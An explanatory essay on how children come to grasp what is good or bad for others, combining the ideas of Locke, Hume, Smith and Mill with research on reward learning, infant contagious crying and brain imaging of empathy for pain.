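# How Experience of Pleasure and Pain Leads to a Concept of What Is Good for Others

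## What has to be explained, and how pleasure and pain become "good for me"

To call something good for someone is to say that it benefits that particular being, or, in philosophers' terms, that it adds to the being's welfare. Infants find some things pleasant and others painful, but they have no concept of what is good for someone. Adults apply this concept to friends, animals and strangers they will never meet, and they often want those others to do well. Philosophers have long asked how people come to think and care about others in this way, and some deny that the concept starts from one's own pleasure and pain. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied parts of this development in children, adults and laboratory animals. More recently, computer scientists have tried to reproduce something like it in artificial agents.

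Ben, who is four, puts his palm on a glowing stove and burns it. A week later he sees Anna, who is three and has never burnt herself, reach for the same stove. Ben may think, or shout, that it would be bad for her. Most of the difficulty is in explaining how he gets from "that hurt me" to this thought, which requires a good deal more. He could have some of what it requires without the rest.

Ben must first have learned to avoid a glowing stove himself. That alone would not lead him to protect Anna. Suppose she touches the stove and screams, and Ben begins to cry too. This may be emotional contagion, which is coming to feel what another person feels without necessarily knowing that the feeling began with her. It may also be affective empathy, which is feeling something like what another feels because she feels it. The two overlap, since a caught feeling is also caused by the other person.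 Neither helps Anna much before she touches the stove, because she feels no pain yet for Ben to share. To warn her in time, he has to work out what she is going to feel. Knowing or inferring another's feelings, with or without sharing them, is cognitive empathy. The easiest way to do it is projection, in which Ben uses his own feelings or preferences as an estimate of hers. Projection works well for hot stoves, but badly when Anna's tastes may differ from his, as with spicy food, or when her situation differs, as when she is wearing oven gloves.

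Ben could know exactly what is coming and watch with interest but without concern. Concern, which psychologists also call sympathy or empathic concern, means wanting someone else to fare well for that person's sake. Being upset isn't the same as concern either. If Ben finds Anna's screams unbearable, he can help her or run into the garden with his hands over his ears. If leaving would relieve him just as well as helping, he feels personal distress, which is his own upset at her suffering.

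The concept itself also has to be explained. A toddler might want Anna to stop crying without any notion of what is good or bad *for her*, as distinct from what pleases or upsets the toddler. The concept also differs from that of what is good without qualification, from no one's point of view in particular. If one biscuit is left, it may be good for Ben to have it and good for Anna to have it, without contradiction. Whether it would be good without qualification that one of them gets it is a separate question.

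Finally, Ben may apply the concept to anyone, including a child he dislikes and a child in a country he has never heard of. This requires generalisation, which means applying what he learned from some cases to similar new ones. It does not yet require an impartial standpoint, from which he would give no extra weight to himself or to people he is close to. For example, Ben can agree that a burn is as bad for a stranger as for his sister and still help his sister first.

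Explaining how Ben comes to think that the stove would be bad for Anna is different from showing that he has a reason to stop her. A complete account of what caused the thought, down to the nerve cells, would leave open whether he ought to act on it, and a sound argument that he ought to would not explain how a four-year-old comes to think it. Hume separated two similar questions in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He observes that a child who has felt pain from a candle flame will keep his hand away from every candle, though no process of argument leads him to do so. As a man who had to act, Hume was content to rely on such expectations, but as a philosopher he wanted to know what they were based on, and he could not find out.

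### Locke's definition

At the end of the seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke gave a short account of how experience gives someone a notion of good. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, he holds that things are good or evil only in reference to pleasure or pain. Good is whatever is "apt to cause or increase pleasure, or diminish pain in us", and evil is the reverse. He also counts as good whatever procures or preserves some other good, or keeps an evil away. Oven gloves are good in this second sense because they prevent burns, even if wearing them gives no pleasure. Since Locke's definition requires only that a thing be "apt to" cause pain, a stove can be an evil even on a day when nobody touches it.

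Locke means pleasures and pains of the mind as well as of the body, and he thinks we can know them only by having them, since no definition can convey them. On this view, without some experience like his burn from the stove, Ben would have no idea of pain, and so no idea of evil, to apply to anybody.

Locke says that the welfare of a man's children or friends gives him constant delight, and that this is why we say he loves them. By the letter of Locke's definition, though, a child's health is a good here because it pleases the father, and the fact that it also pleases the child is irrelevant. One can easily repair the wording by letting "us" stand for whoever the thing is good for, so that "bad for Anna" means "apt to cause pain in Anna". But Locke does not explain why a creature who knows only his own pleasures would ever make that substitution, or why he would care about the result. He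 says he is concerned here only with the bare ideas of the passions.

### How a burn gives the stove a value

The stove did not look bad to Ben before it burnt him, so Locke's definition needs a mechanism, which psychologists call conditioning. Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal comes to respond to a neutral cue, such as a sound, if food or something else that matters to it regularly follows. Edward Thorndike, who watched cats escape from puzzle boxes, concluded that animals repeat actions with pleasant outcomes and drop actions with unpleasant ones. Ben learns in both ways, because he comes to fear the stove's glow and is less likely to reach for it again.

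Animals seem to learn from the gap between what they expect and what they get. It isn't enough for a cue and an outcome to occur close together. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment that showed this. Leon Kamin first trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, and then added another cue alongside it. The rats learned next to nothing about the added cue, even though the outcome followed it every time, because the first cue had "blocked" it.

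Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972. In its simplest form, which *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies to recordings from monkeys, the learner keeps one number and corrects it after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value of the cue or action, the current prediction of how good or bad the outcome will be. The reward, r, is the signal that marks the actual outcome as better or worse for the learner, and it can be negative. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of this error used to correct V.

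Let a burn count as −1, let α be 0.5, and let Ben begin with no expectation at all.

| Touch | V before | r | Error (r − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.875 |

Every touch hurts as much as the one before, but each changes the value half as much, because Ben has come to expect the pain. If he then touches the stove on a day when it is cold, r is 0 and the error is +0.875. The outcome isn't pleasant, but it is better than expected, so V rises to about −0.44. A real child would probably need fewer than three burns. A higher α captures that (at 0.9, one burn takes V to −0.9), and the full Rescorla-Wagner model has separate terms that enlarge the correction when the cue or the outcome is more salient. The model also accounts for blocking. Once the glow predicts the burn completely, the error is zero,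 so if someone then puts a red sticker on the stove, the sticker acquires no value from the next burn.

People learn about pain in much this way. Li, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and distinct neural pathways of aversive and appetitive pain-related learning*, treated a patch of skin on the forearm with capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies burn, and kept it at a moderately painful temperature. They then showed participants geometric shapes on a screen. After one shape the heat usually rose, after another it usually fell, and after a control shape it stayed the same. The 68 adults whose ratings the researchers analysed came to find the first shape more unpleasant and the second more pleasant. The shapes had thus acquired valence, meaning that they felt pleasant or unpleasant, from what they predicted. Relief acted as a reward, and participants rated the cooler temperature,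 which averaged 25 °C, as clearly pleasant. This is a fair demonstration of Locke's claim that the lessening of a pain "operates, as a pleasure".

Once the temperature changes stopped, the shape that had signaled relief returned to its original rating, but the shape that had signaled pain ended about 13.5 points more unpleasant than it began on a 100-point scale. This is weak support for the common belief that lessons about harm outlast lessons about benefit, because the control shape also ended about 7 points more unpleasant than it began, and Li and colleagues class the comparison as exploratory.

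The brain appears to contain something close to the error term. Dudhabhate and Costa recount that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that 55 to 80 per cent of the midbrain dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues later showed that this signal can cause learning. When they switched on rats' dopamine neurons with light, the rats learned about a cue that would otherwise have stayed blocked. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* reviews evidence that many of the circuits involved in reward learning play similar roles for pain.

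The formula is only an approximation. The activity of some dopamine neurons does not look like an error signal, and dopamine also supports learning where there is no reward to predict. There is also evidence against a fixed learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone preceded sugar water. The mice needed about 94 trials to learn with a minute between trials and about 9 with ten minutes between them, so the total time was about the same. Electric shocks gave a similar result. A fixed α per trial cannot produce that pattern. If the finding extends to children, which the experiment did not test, it would help to explain why they learn so much from a rare event like a burn. These details matter less for explaining "bad for me" than the general idea that people keep an estimate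 of how things will turn out and revise it when they turn out differently.

### Values for situations never met

Ben needs more than one number attached to one stove, because he also has to stay away from the neighbours' stove, a toaster element and the embers of a garden fire. He can do this with a learned reward model, a function that predicts how rewarding a situation will be, even one he has never experienced.

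A very simple model gives each feature of a situation a number and adds up the numbers. Suppose Ben registers whether a thing glows, whether it is metal and whether it is in the kitchen, and all three numbers start at 0. He burns himself on the stove, which has all three features. The error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.2 each number drops to −0.2. Then he touches a cold saucepan, which is metal and in the kitchen but does not glow. The predicted value is −0.4 but nothing bad happens, so the error of +0.4 raises "metal" and "kitchen" to −0.12, while "glows" stays at −0.2. As harmless saucepans and painful stoves alternate, "glows" approaches −1 and the other two return towards 0. Ben now has a strongly negative value for the glowing embers, though he has never touched them and they are neither metal nor in the kitchen.

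Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, builds a theory of human values on this sort of learning. He defines reward as what the learner receives in a situation, and value as what the learner can expect to obtain from then on. He suggests that people form concepts that group situations with similar rewards, and that they come to value those concepts for their own sake. Some support comes from a program that DeepMind trained on Atari games. Some *Space Invaders* screens that looked quite different but had similar expected scores were close together in the program's internal representation. An example from therapy also supports the idea. Someone afraid of snakes refuses a trip to the zoo, later grows anxious about situations in which an invitation to the zoo might come up, and then about whatever might lead to those. The comparison with the program is suggestive but weak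 evidence about people, and Sotala calls his definition preliminary.

Stored numbers of this kind don't account for how the value of the same thing changes with an animal's bodily state. Rats normally dislike a very salty taste and come to dislike a cue that precedes it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how the same cue becomes attractive when their bodies run short of sodium. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, salt's value reverses even in animals that have never been short of salt before and so have had no chance to learn that it would now do them good. An average over their past experience would still be negative, so the rats must combine what they learned about the cue with the present state of their bodies. A reward model needs that state as an input to predict their behaviour.

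All the burns that shaped Ben's own model happened to Ben. It is disputed whether a value learned this way extends to another person's hand without some further ingredient.

### Wanting and liking

So far "reward" has covered two things that usually go together, enjoying something and being drawn to it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that he thought they were two aspects of the same thing until the late 1980s, when results from rats changed his mind.

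Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, which gives researchers a measure of "liking" that does not depend on what the animal chooses. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. They never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without showing any more pleasure in it. Patients whose dopamine had been depleted by Parkinson's disease gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic towards them.

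In the oddest case, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose and another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they were in fact pressing the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without pleasure or conscious desire. They put "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks because these processes can occur without awareness. This caution is justified because rats can't report pleasure, so researchers have to infer it from behavior such as lip-licking.

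Edmund Rolls resists the split between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents his theory that a single specification of a goal, by the genes or by learning, accounts for both the effort to reach it and the emotion on getting it. This simple account explains why wanting and liking so often agree. It less easily explains an animal that still enjoys sugar but will not cross the cage for it, unless the damage impaired the brain systems for pursuit and left the goal intact. In that case, the two views are closer than they sound. On both views, someone's pursuit of a thing does not prove that she enjoys it.

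Locke described a similar case, a drunkard who sees his health and estate wasting, admits that they matter more than a glass of wine, and goes to the tavern anyway. From such cases Locke concluded, contrary to what he had earlier published, that the greater good does not move the will until a person feels uneasy for the lack of it. The cocaine experiment suggests that even this feeling may not be needed to move the will.

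Anna, too, wants to touch the stove, which is bright and interesting. If Ben judged what is good for her by what she reaches for, he would help her onto a chair so she could touch it.

### Bitter medicine and the experience machine

"Good for me" also cannot mean "pleasant to me now". Suppose Ben has an infection and the syrup for it tastes foul. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's temporal difference learning, the standard extension of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, defines the value of a situation as the sum of present and predicted rewards, with later rewards discounted. If the taste scores −0.3, recovery two days later scores +1, and each day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the value of taking the syrup is −0.3 + 0.81 = 0.51, so Ben should swallow it. Locke reaches the same result by comparison, because he counts the cause of a lesser pain as good when the alternative is a greater pain.

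But four-year-olds discount steeply. If each day's delay halves a reward, the sum becomes −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, and Ben spits the syrup out, even though he is right about both the taste and the recovery. His mother still thinks the medicine is good for him, and hardly anyone would say that his impatience changes that. His welfare is therefore distinct from the value his own learning assigns. It looks more like something that his learning tracks, well or badly, and that another person can sometimes see better than he can.

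All this is compatible with the view that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain over a whole life. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued against that view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. Once inside, you would believe it was really happening. Nozick expects you to refuse to plug in for life, because people want to do certain things, not merely to experience doing them, and want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. If the refusal is sound, then something besides how your life feels from the inside is good for you.

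Defenders of pleasure can reply that people may refuse because they do not trust the machine or because they have children to look after, and neither reason bears on whether the life inside would be good for them. The distinction between wanting and liking also helps their case, since a strong desire for real friends does not by itself show that real friends benefit anyone more than perfect imitations would. Sotala's theory suggests that we might value real friendship and achievement for their own sake because they have gone along with reward all our lives. That would explain the refusal without showing whether it is wise, much as Hume could explain the child's fear of candles without justifying it.

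The disagreement affects how much Ben has to know about Anna. If her welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, he needs to predict how she will feel. If it includes more than that, he may need some idea of what is worth having in her life or, on Stephen Darwall's account, of what someone who cared about her ought to want for her sake. A burn is bad for her on any of these views. But they would differ about what is good for her if, thirty years later, she were happily married to a man who was deceiving her, and Ben had found out.

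## How one person comes to share another's pleasure or pain

When Anna burns her hand on a stove, only she feels the burn, but her scream may be enough to make Ben cry. In *Of the love of fame*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume calls our readiness to take on one another's feelings "sympathy" and says that few facts about human nature are as remarkable. Psychologists now use the word for concern, but Hume means the process by which one person's joy, anger or grief produces a similar feeling in someone else.

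### Hume's route from a sign to a feeling

Ben can't perceive Anna's pain. He sees her face and hears her scream, and because he knows what usually makes people scream, he infers that she is in pain. So far he has only an idea of her pain. He takes the pain to be hers, and he believes that she feels it as he would believe any other fact about her.

Hume explains how the idea becomes the feeling with a doctrine from the beginning of the *Treatise*. Ideas are copies of impressions, his word for sensations and emotions as we actually have them, and the two differ only in "force and vivacity". The thought of a fright, for example, is a fainter version of the fright. Ben's idea of Anna's distress therefore only has to become livelier to turn into distress.

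The extra liveliness comes from Ben's awareness of himself. Hume holds that each of us always has an extremely lively conception of our own person, and that some of this liveliness passes to whatever we connect with ourselves. Ben connects Anna with himself because she is standing next to him and because she resembles him, as all human beings are broadly alike in body and mind. The connection is stronger if she is also his sister or he has known her for a long time. When it is strong enough, his idea of her emotion becomes lively enough to turn into the emotion itself.

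It follows that people should sympathise more with those who share their language, country or character, and less with those who are far away. Hume tests this on men of good family who have lost their money. They often leave home to do menial work among strangers, where they find poverty easier to bear. At home, the people who looked down on them were both relatives and neighbours. Abroad, their relatives are far away and their neighbours are strangers, so neither group's contempt hurts as much. The example is clever because it separates kinship from physical closeness, but there are simpler explanations. Someone who moves away hears less of what his family thinks of him. Hume adds that such a man hides his birth, so his new neighbours do not know how far he has fallen.

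Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume reports that when he looks into himself he finds particular perceptions but never an impression of a self. This is a well-known difficulty for the theory, because it leaves unclear what lends its vividness to the idea of Anna's pain. Perhaps an ordinary awareness of one's own body and feelings would do. I find it harder to set aside the problem that Ben can vividly picture Anna's burn without his own palm starting to hurt. Hume does say that we can make ourselves feel ill by imagining illness, but he thinks ideas turn into impressions most noticeably with opinions and emotions, which depend more on the mind's own workings than sensations do. If so, Ben comes to share Anna's distress rather than the physical pain of her burn.

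### Smith's change of place

In *Of the Sense of Propriety*, the opening part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that if our brother is on the rack, we cannot sense what he feels and can only imagine ourselves in his situation. Since our imagination copies our own sensations and not his, we feel a weaker version of what we would feel in his place. As evidence, Smith notes that people pull back their own leg when they see a blow about to fall on someone else's, and that people watching a dancer on a slack rope twist and sway as if to keep their own balance.

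Smith accepts that a smiling or sorrowful face can affect us at once, but he thinks it does so by suggesting that something good or bad has happened to the person. His best example is anger. A furious man does not make us furious on his behalf if we don't know what provoked him, and we are more likely to side with whoever he is shouting at. Even with grief, we feel rather little until we have an answer to the question "What has befallen you?" Hume lists resentment among the passions he catches from others, but he has no ready explanation for why we are reluctant to catch it from a stranger.

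The difference matters in the stove example. Smith's onlookers flinch before the blow lands, and Ben can likewise flinch while Anna's hand is still moving toward the stove, before she screams. Hume could explain this by letting Ben infer the pain from its cause instead of its effects, but then Ben, like Smith's onlookers, would be responding to her situation.

People who respond to another person's situation sometimes feel things that the other person does not. In Smith's examples, we blush for a rude man who is not embarrassed, and we pity someone who has lost his reason, though he laughs and sings. We also pity the dead for lying in a cold grave, because we imagine our own living minds inside their bodies. None of this is affective empathy, because the other person has no such feeling to share. But we aren't always wrong about the other person's welfare when we react this way. If welfare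 includes more than pleasure, as Nozick's experience machine suggests, then the man who laughs and sings may be badly off, and an onlooker who pities him has noticed something that one who only caught his cheerfulness would miss. Smith thinks our pity for the dead, however, is an illusion.

### Hoffman's five routes

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman described five ways people come to share another person's feelings, any of which could lead Ben to feel some of Anna's distress. He set out his theory most fully in *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000).

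| Route | How Ben comes to feel distress |
|---|---|
| Mimicry | His face copies Anna's grimace without his meaning it to, and feedback from his own muscles makes him feel some of what goes with a grimace. |
| Conditioning | He has often been upset at the same moment as somebody else, so other people's signs of distress now upset him. |
| Direct association | The glowing ring and Anna's red palm remind him of his own burn and bring back some of how it felt. |
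| Verbally mediated association | He was out of the room, but his mother describes what happened, and her words call up the same memory. |
| Role-taking | He imagines himself in Anna's place, or imagines how the burn feels to her. |

Conditioning depends on earlier occasions when Ben and another person were distressed at the same time. An infant might feel uneasy whenever his tense mother holds him stiffly, and later feel uneasy just from seeing her tense face. Direct association requires only that Ben has been burned himself. Both use the kind of learning that gave the stove its value for Ben. Role-taking is close to what Smith described.

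Mimicry, conditioning and direct association are involuntary and do not require language, so they could work in a very young child. Several routes probably operate at once when an injured person is in full view. Having several routes would make sharing reliable, since Ben could respond even if Anna had her back to him. It also makes the theory hard to test on everyday cases, because almost any response will fit at least one route.

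### Crying in the newborn ward

Newborns can't picture themselves in anyone else's place, so if they catch distress from one another, one of the simpler routes must be working almost from birth. In 1971 Marvin Simner played recordings to three-day-old babies. They cried more at the cry of a baby about their own age than at white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. Abraham Sagi and Hoffman confirmed in 1976 that newborns respond more to other newborns' cries than to other sounds of equal loudness. In 1982 Grace Martin and Russell Clark found that calm newborns cried much more at another newborn's cry than at an older infant's. According to *Depressed Mothers' Newborns Show Less Discrimination of Other Newborns' Cry Sounds*, the babies in Martin and Clark's study did not cry at recordings of their own cries.

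Dondi, Simion and Caltran (1999) played 20 awake newborns either their own cry or another baby's. Those who heard another baby showed a distressed expression more often and for longer than those who heard themselves, and they sucked less during the first minute of the sound than they had before it. Another 20 newborns, who were asleep, reacted similarly but later and less strongly. In *Contagious crying beyond the first days of life*, Geangu, Benga and colleagues (2010) found that the sound of a baby crying in pain also increased distress in infants of one, three, six and nine months, and that this response did not decline with age.

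These results show that newborns treat a newborn's cry differently from several other sounds. Many researchers have taken them to show that human beings are born with a basic form of empathy. But in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?*, Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017) argue that newborns may be reacting to how the cry sounds and not to the distress it expresses. A sound can be unpleasant without arousing sympathy, as when a fork scrapes across a plate. In *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) cite a study in which adults rated the unpleasantness of 75 sounds from 0 to 9. A knife scraping a bottle was rated the most unpleasant, at 8.10, and a baby's cry came 25th, at 5.92.

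Their other main argument is that if newborns were sharing distress, we would expect them to respond to an older baby's distress too. Ruffman and colleagues suggest that newborns may simply find newborn cries, which are lower in pitch, more unpleasant. I doubt this part of the explanation, because the adults in the rating study tended to find higher-frequency sounds worse. Unless newborns hear differently, the older infants' cries should have bothered them more. The general objection still holds, though, because white noise and silence are poor controls for a sound as harsh as a cry.

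Ruffman and colleagues therefore tried a better comparison with 52 two-year-olds and 61 adults. Each participant watched one-minute videos of a baby crying, a baby laughing, a baby babbling, and a baby with a neutral expression accompanied by white noise that rose and fell in pitch as the babies' voices did. Coders who did not know which video was playing rated the participants' faces for happiness and sadness. The adults looked sadder during the crying video than during any other. The toddlers looked slightly sad during both the crying and the white noise, with little difference between the two. They looked happier when the baby laughed, so they were not indifferent to the babies. This suggests that two-year-olds share a stranger's pleasure more clearly than a stranger's distress.

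A much larger study favours contagion. In *Contagious Crying Revisited* (2025), Vreden, Renner and colleagues tested 313 infants aged ten to eleven months: 203 in the Ugandan city of Mbarara, 53 in rural Uganda and 57 in north-east England. The infants watched a video of bubbles while they heard a minute of crying, laughing, babbling or an artificial siren that rose and fell in loudness as the crying did. They sat on their mothers' laps, and the mothers' ears were covered so that they would not pass on a reaction to the sounds. A thermal camera measured the temperature of each infant's nose, which changes when emotional arousal alters blood flow under the skin.

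Nose temperature changed more during crying and laughing than during the siren, and more during crying than during babbling. The infants also reacted more strongly in their behaviour to crying than to the siren or laughing. This makes it unlikely that infants of this age respond to crying only because the sound is unpleasant. The temperature results alone are weaker evidence, because the researchers analysed the size of the change but not its direction, and a baby can be aroused without being distressed. The siren also matched the crying's pattern of loudness but not all of its other features.

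Infants passed a test that two-year-olds failed, which is odd. Vreden and colleagues suggest that the toddlers could control their feelings during a one-minute video. That may be right, but the recordings in Vreden and colleagues' own study also lasted a minute, so the explanation works only if toddlers are better than infants at calming themselves. Neither study can show what happens in newborns, who have had only a few days to learn anything.

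### Learning to catch a feeling

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), accepts that newborns cry when they hear crying but denies that they were born with a tendency to feel what others feel. On her "learned matching" hypothesis, emotional contagion depends on associations between how an emotion feels and how it looks or sounds. A newborn can form one of these associations alone, perhaps within a few days, because whenever he cries he feels distress and hears crying.

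The correction formula used earlier for the stove can illustrate this. Let the strength of the association between the sound of crying and the feeling of distress begin at 0, and let each bout of crying close a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After 20 bouts the strength is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Suppose another newborn's cry shares 80 per cent of the relevant features with the baby's own cry, and an older infant's shares half. Multiplying the strength by these shares gives distress of about 0.70 for the newborn's cry and 0.44 for the older infant's. The numbers are invented, but Simner also found that newborns responded more to another newborn's cry than to an older infant's. Heyes argues that if newborns had inherited a disposition to share distress, there would be no obvious reason for it to work less well with older infants.

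On this hypothesis, a baby should respond most strongly to a recording of his own cry. Simner found some evidence that newborns do, but Martin and Clark, and later Dondi and colleagues, found the opposite. Heyes replies that Martin and Clark's babies had themselves cried only 30 seconds before the test, so the other baby's cry was more novel to them. This is plausible, but if novelty can outweigh similarity, comparisons with a baby's own cry give little support to either side.

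Faces are harder to learn about than cries because nobody can see his own face without a mirror, so the infant has to learn from other people's. Sometimes the same event affects both people, as when a slamming door startles them and each sees a startled face while feeling startled. Carers also imitate infants, which psychologists call affect mirroring. If Ben's mother pulled a sad face whenever he looked sad as a baby, he saw a sad face when he felt sad. According to studies that Heyes cites, Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with carers. During this time the two match each other's behaviour roughly once a minute, and in 79 per cent of these cases the carer has copied the infant. Mothers mirror anger and sadness as well as happiness.

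Infants have ample opportunity to learn in this way, but it is less clear whether they do. Heyes notes that children of depressed mothers receive less mirroring and are less empathic. This correlation may have another cause, though. *Depressed Mothers' Newborns* reports that these mothers' babies distinguish less between their own cries and other babies' even as newborns, when a shortage of mirroring has had little time to matter.

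Experiments with rats provide stronger evidence. Rats freeze when they see another rat receive electric shocks, but only if they have been shocked themselves. This fits learned matching, since a rat that has never felt a shock, or heard itself squeal during one, has had no chance to connect the signs with the feeling. Locke might have expected this result too, since he thought we can know a pain only by having it. However, earlier shocks may instead make rats more fearful of everything.

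Basil Englis and colleagues showed in 1982 that adults' responses to other people's emotions can be reversed. Participants who repeatedly felt something unpleasant while watching another person in distress later responded more strongly to that distress. When they felt something pleasant instead, the response weakened. After just 16 trials of this mismatched training, measures of their bodies and faces showed either indifference to the other person's emotions or a response that Englis and colleagues called "envious" or "sadistic". The experiment shows that learning can easily alter contagion, but not that learning created it, since animals can also learn to avoid a taste they liked from birth.

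Frans de Waal and Stephanie Preston argue instead that evolution favoured contagion because it made mammals better parents and group members. They point out that animals catch emotions more readily from familiar companions. Heyes replies that both theories predict this, because familiar companions are also the ones with whom an animal has most often shared a fright. She accepts that genes affect how empathic people are, but says no study has shown that genes are the reason distress evokes distress rather than delight. Engineers have also built robots that learn to respond to an expression with the same expression. A person imitates the robot's facial expressions, and the robot associates what its camera records with its own internal state. It later answers a smile or a frown with its own. This shows that the method can work, but not that babies use it.

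I think learned matching explains the newborn results at least as well as the inborn alternative does, and it explains the rat results better. The decisive experiment would vary how much mirroring infants receive and measure the effect on their emotional contagion. Depriving babies of mirroring would be unethical, but researchers could ask some parents to do more of it.

### Whether shared pain is really pain

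Hume claimed that the idea of another's passion can turn into "the very passion itself". Smith said only that it becomes something weaker than that passion and "not altogether unlike" it. Researchers can compare the two claims using brain scans.

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women, each with her partner sitting next to the scanner. Electrodes on both partners' hands delivered shocks, some of them painful, and a coloured signal showed who was about to receive one. Activity rose in the woman's anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex both when she was in pain and when her partner was. Researchers associate these regions with how unpleasant a pain is. Regions that register where a pain is and how it feels on the skin responded mainly to her own shocks. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed more activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex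 when their partners were in pain.

Later studies have often found the same overlap. The brain also responds quickly to another's pain. Heyes cites recordings of the brain's electrical activity in which the response begins about 140 milliseconds after people see someone in pain, even when they are distracted. The evidence for disgust goes beyond scans. Electrical stimulation of the anterior insula makes people feel disgusted, and damage there impairs both their own disgust and their ability to recognise it in a face.

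But an overlap on a brain scan doesn't prove that two experiences involve the same neurons. The smallest unit that a scanner measures contains an enormous number of neurons, so the two experiences could activate the same spot through different cells. In 2016, Anjali Krishnan, Tor Wager and colleagues therefore looked at patterns of activity across many such units. They applied painful heat to participants' limbs and also showed them photographs of injuries to other people's hands and feet. They then built one statistical model to predict how strong a participant's own pain was, and another to predict how strongly the participant responded to the photographs. Each model predicted its own kind of pain very well in new people, but did no better than chance on the other kind. The pattern for other people's pain lay largely in regions that are active when we think about what others believe and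 feel.

This counts against the idea that Ben's brain simply re-enacts Anna's burn. It doesn't rule out something common to both experiences, because models built to predict one kind of pain may rely on whatever is distinctive about it. Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues had reported in 2011 that felt and seen pain produced similar patterns of activity within small parts of the insula and cingulate. A photograph of a stranger's foot is also less moving than seeing one's partner receive shocks.

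In 2015, Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues tested whether reducing people's own pain would also reduce their empathy for another person's pain, rather than comparing scans of the two experiences. They gave some of their 102 participants a placebo and told them it was an effective painkiller. Those who responded to it felt less pain from shocks to their own hand and reported less empathy when another person received shocks. Activity in the anterior insula and the neighbouring midcingulate cortex fell in both cases. In a second experiment, with 50 participants, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, naltrexone, removed the placebo's effect on participants' own pain and restored their empathy to a normal level.

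That a fake painkiller reduced shared pain, and naltrexone brought it back, suggests that shared pain involves one's own pain system. The placebo might still have worked by dulling unpleasant feelings in general. In 2021 the same group found that it also reduced the unpleasantness of disagreeable touch, both felt and shared, but naltrexone did not reverse this effect as it had for pain. So part of the link seems specific to pain. Helena Hartmann, working with the group, gave participants a placebo treatment on the right hand only. It did not specifically reduce their empathy for people with injured right hands, which suggests that they were not simulating the sensation in their own right hands.

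Together, the experiments fit Smith's cautious wording better than Hume's bold one. When Ben shares Anna's pain, he probably shares some of its unpleasantness, the part of pain that Locke's definition of evil depends on. He feels little or none of the heat in her palm.

### Whose pain it is, and what to do about it

Two people can have the same feeling without sharing it. If thunder frightens Ben and Anna at the same moment, their fear matches, but neither person's fear caused the other's. Even if Anna's fear did cause Ben's, he may not know it. According to Heyes, who draws on Frédérique de Vignemont and Singer, he would have to think that Anna is afraid, that he is afraid, and that he is afraid because she is. A three-day-old baby presumably thinks none of this. In Hume's account, Ben infers Anna's pain from her scream before he feels anything, so he believes from the start that the pain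 is hers. With mimicry or conditioning, he may become upset first and only later, if at all, work out why.

Sharing Anna's distress does not by itself determine what Ben does. In Heyes's model, his decision also depends on how he regards Anna and what else he wants. According to *Caring babies* (Davidov, 2020), Hoffman holds that for roughly their first year, infants feel contagious distress but not concern for the other person.

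People can also help others while sharing less of their pain. In recordings that Heyes discusses, doctors' brains responded more weakly than other people's to the sight of someone in pain, and the difference appeared after only 110 milliseconds. Doctors still spend their working lives relieving pain. This doesn't prove that concern can exist without any shared feeling, because doctors may have shared more of others' pain when they chose the job, and they are paid for their work. But a doctor who winced with the patient at every needle would probably be worse at giving injections.

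## How people work out what is pleasant or painful for someone else

A doctor who no longer winces at a needle still has to know how much it hurts. Ben likewise has to predict how a burn would feel to Anna before she has any pain for him to share, and he knows how his own burn felt better than he knows anything else about burns.

### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill argued in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865) that we infer other people's feelings by analogy with our own. In his own case, Mill finds a regular sequence: something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and he behaves in a certain way. In other people, he can observe the first and last steps but not the feeling. Since their bodies are like his and they behave as he does, he concludes that they have feelings like his. When Ben sees Anna's palm on the stove and hears her scream, he can infer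 her pain in the same way. Before she touches the stove, he has to predict both the scream and the pain.

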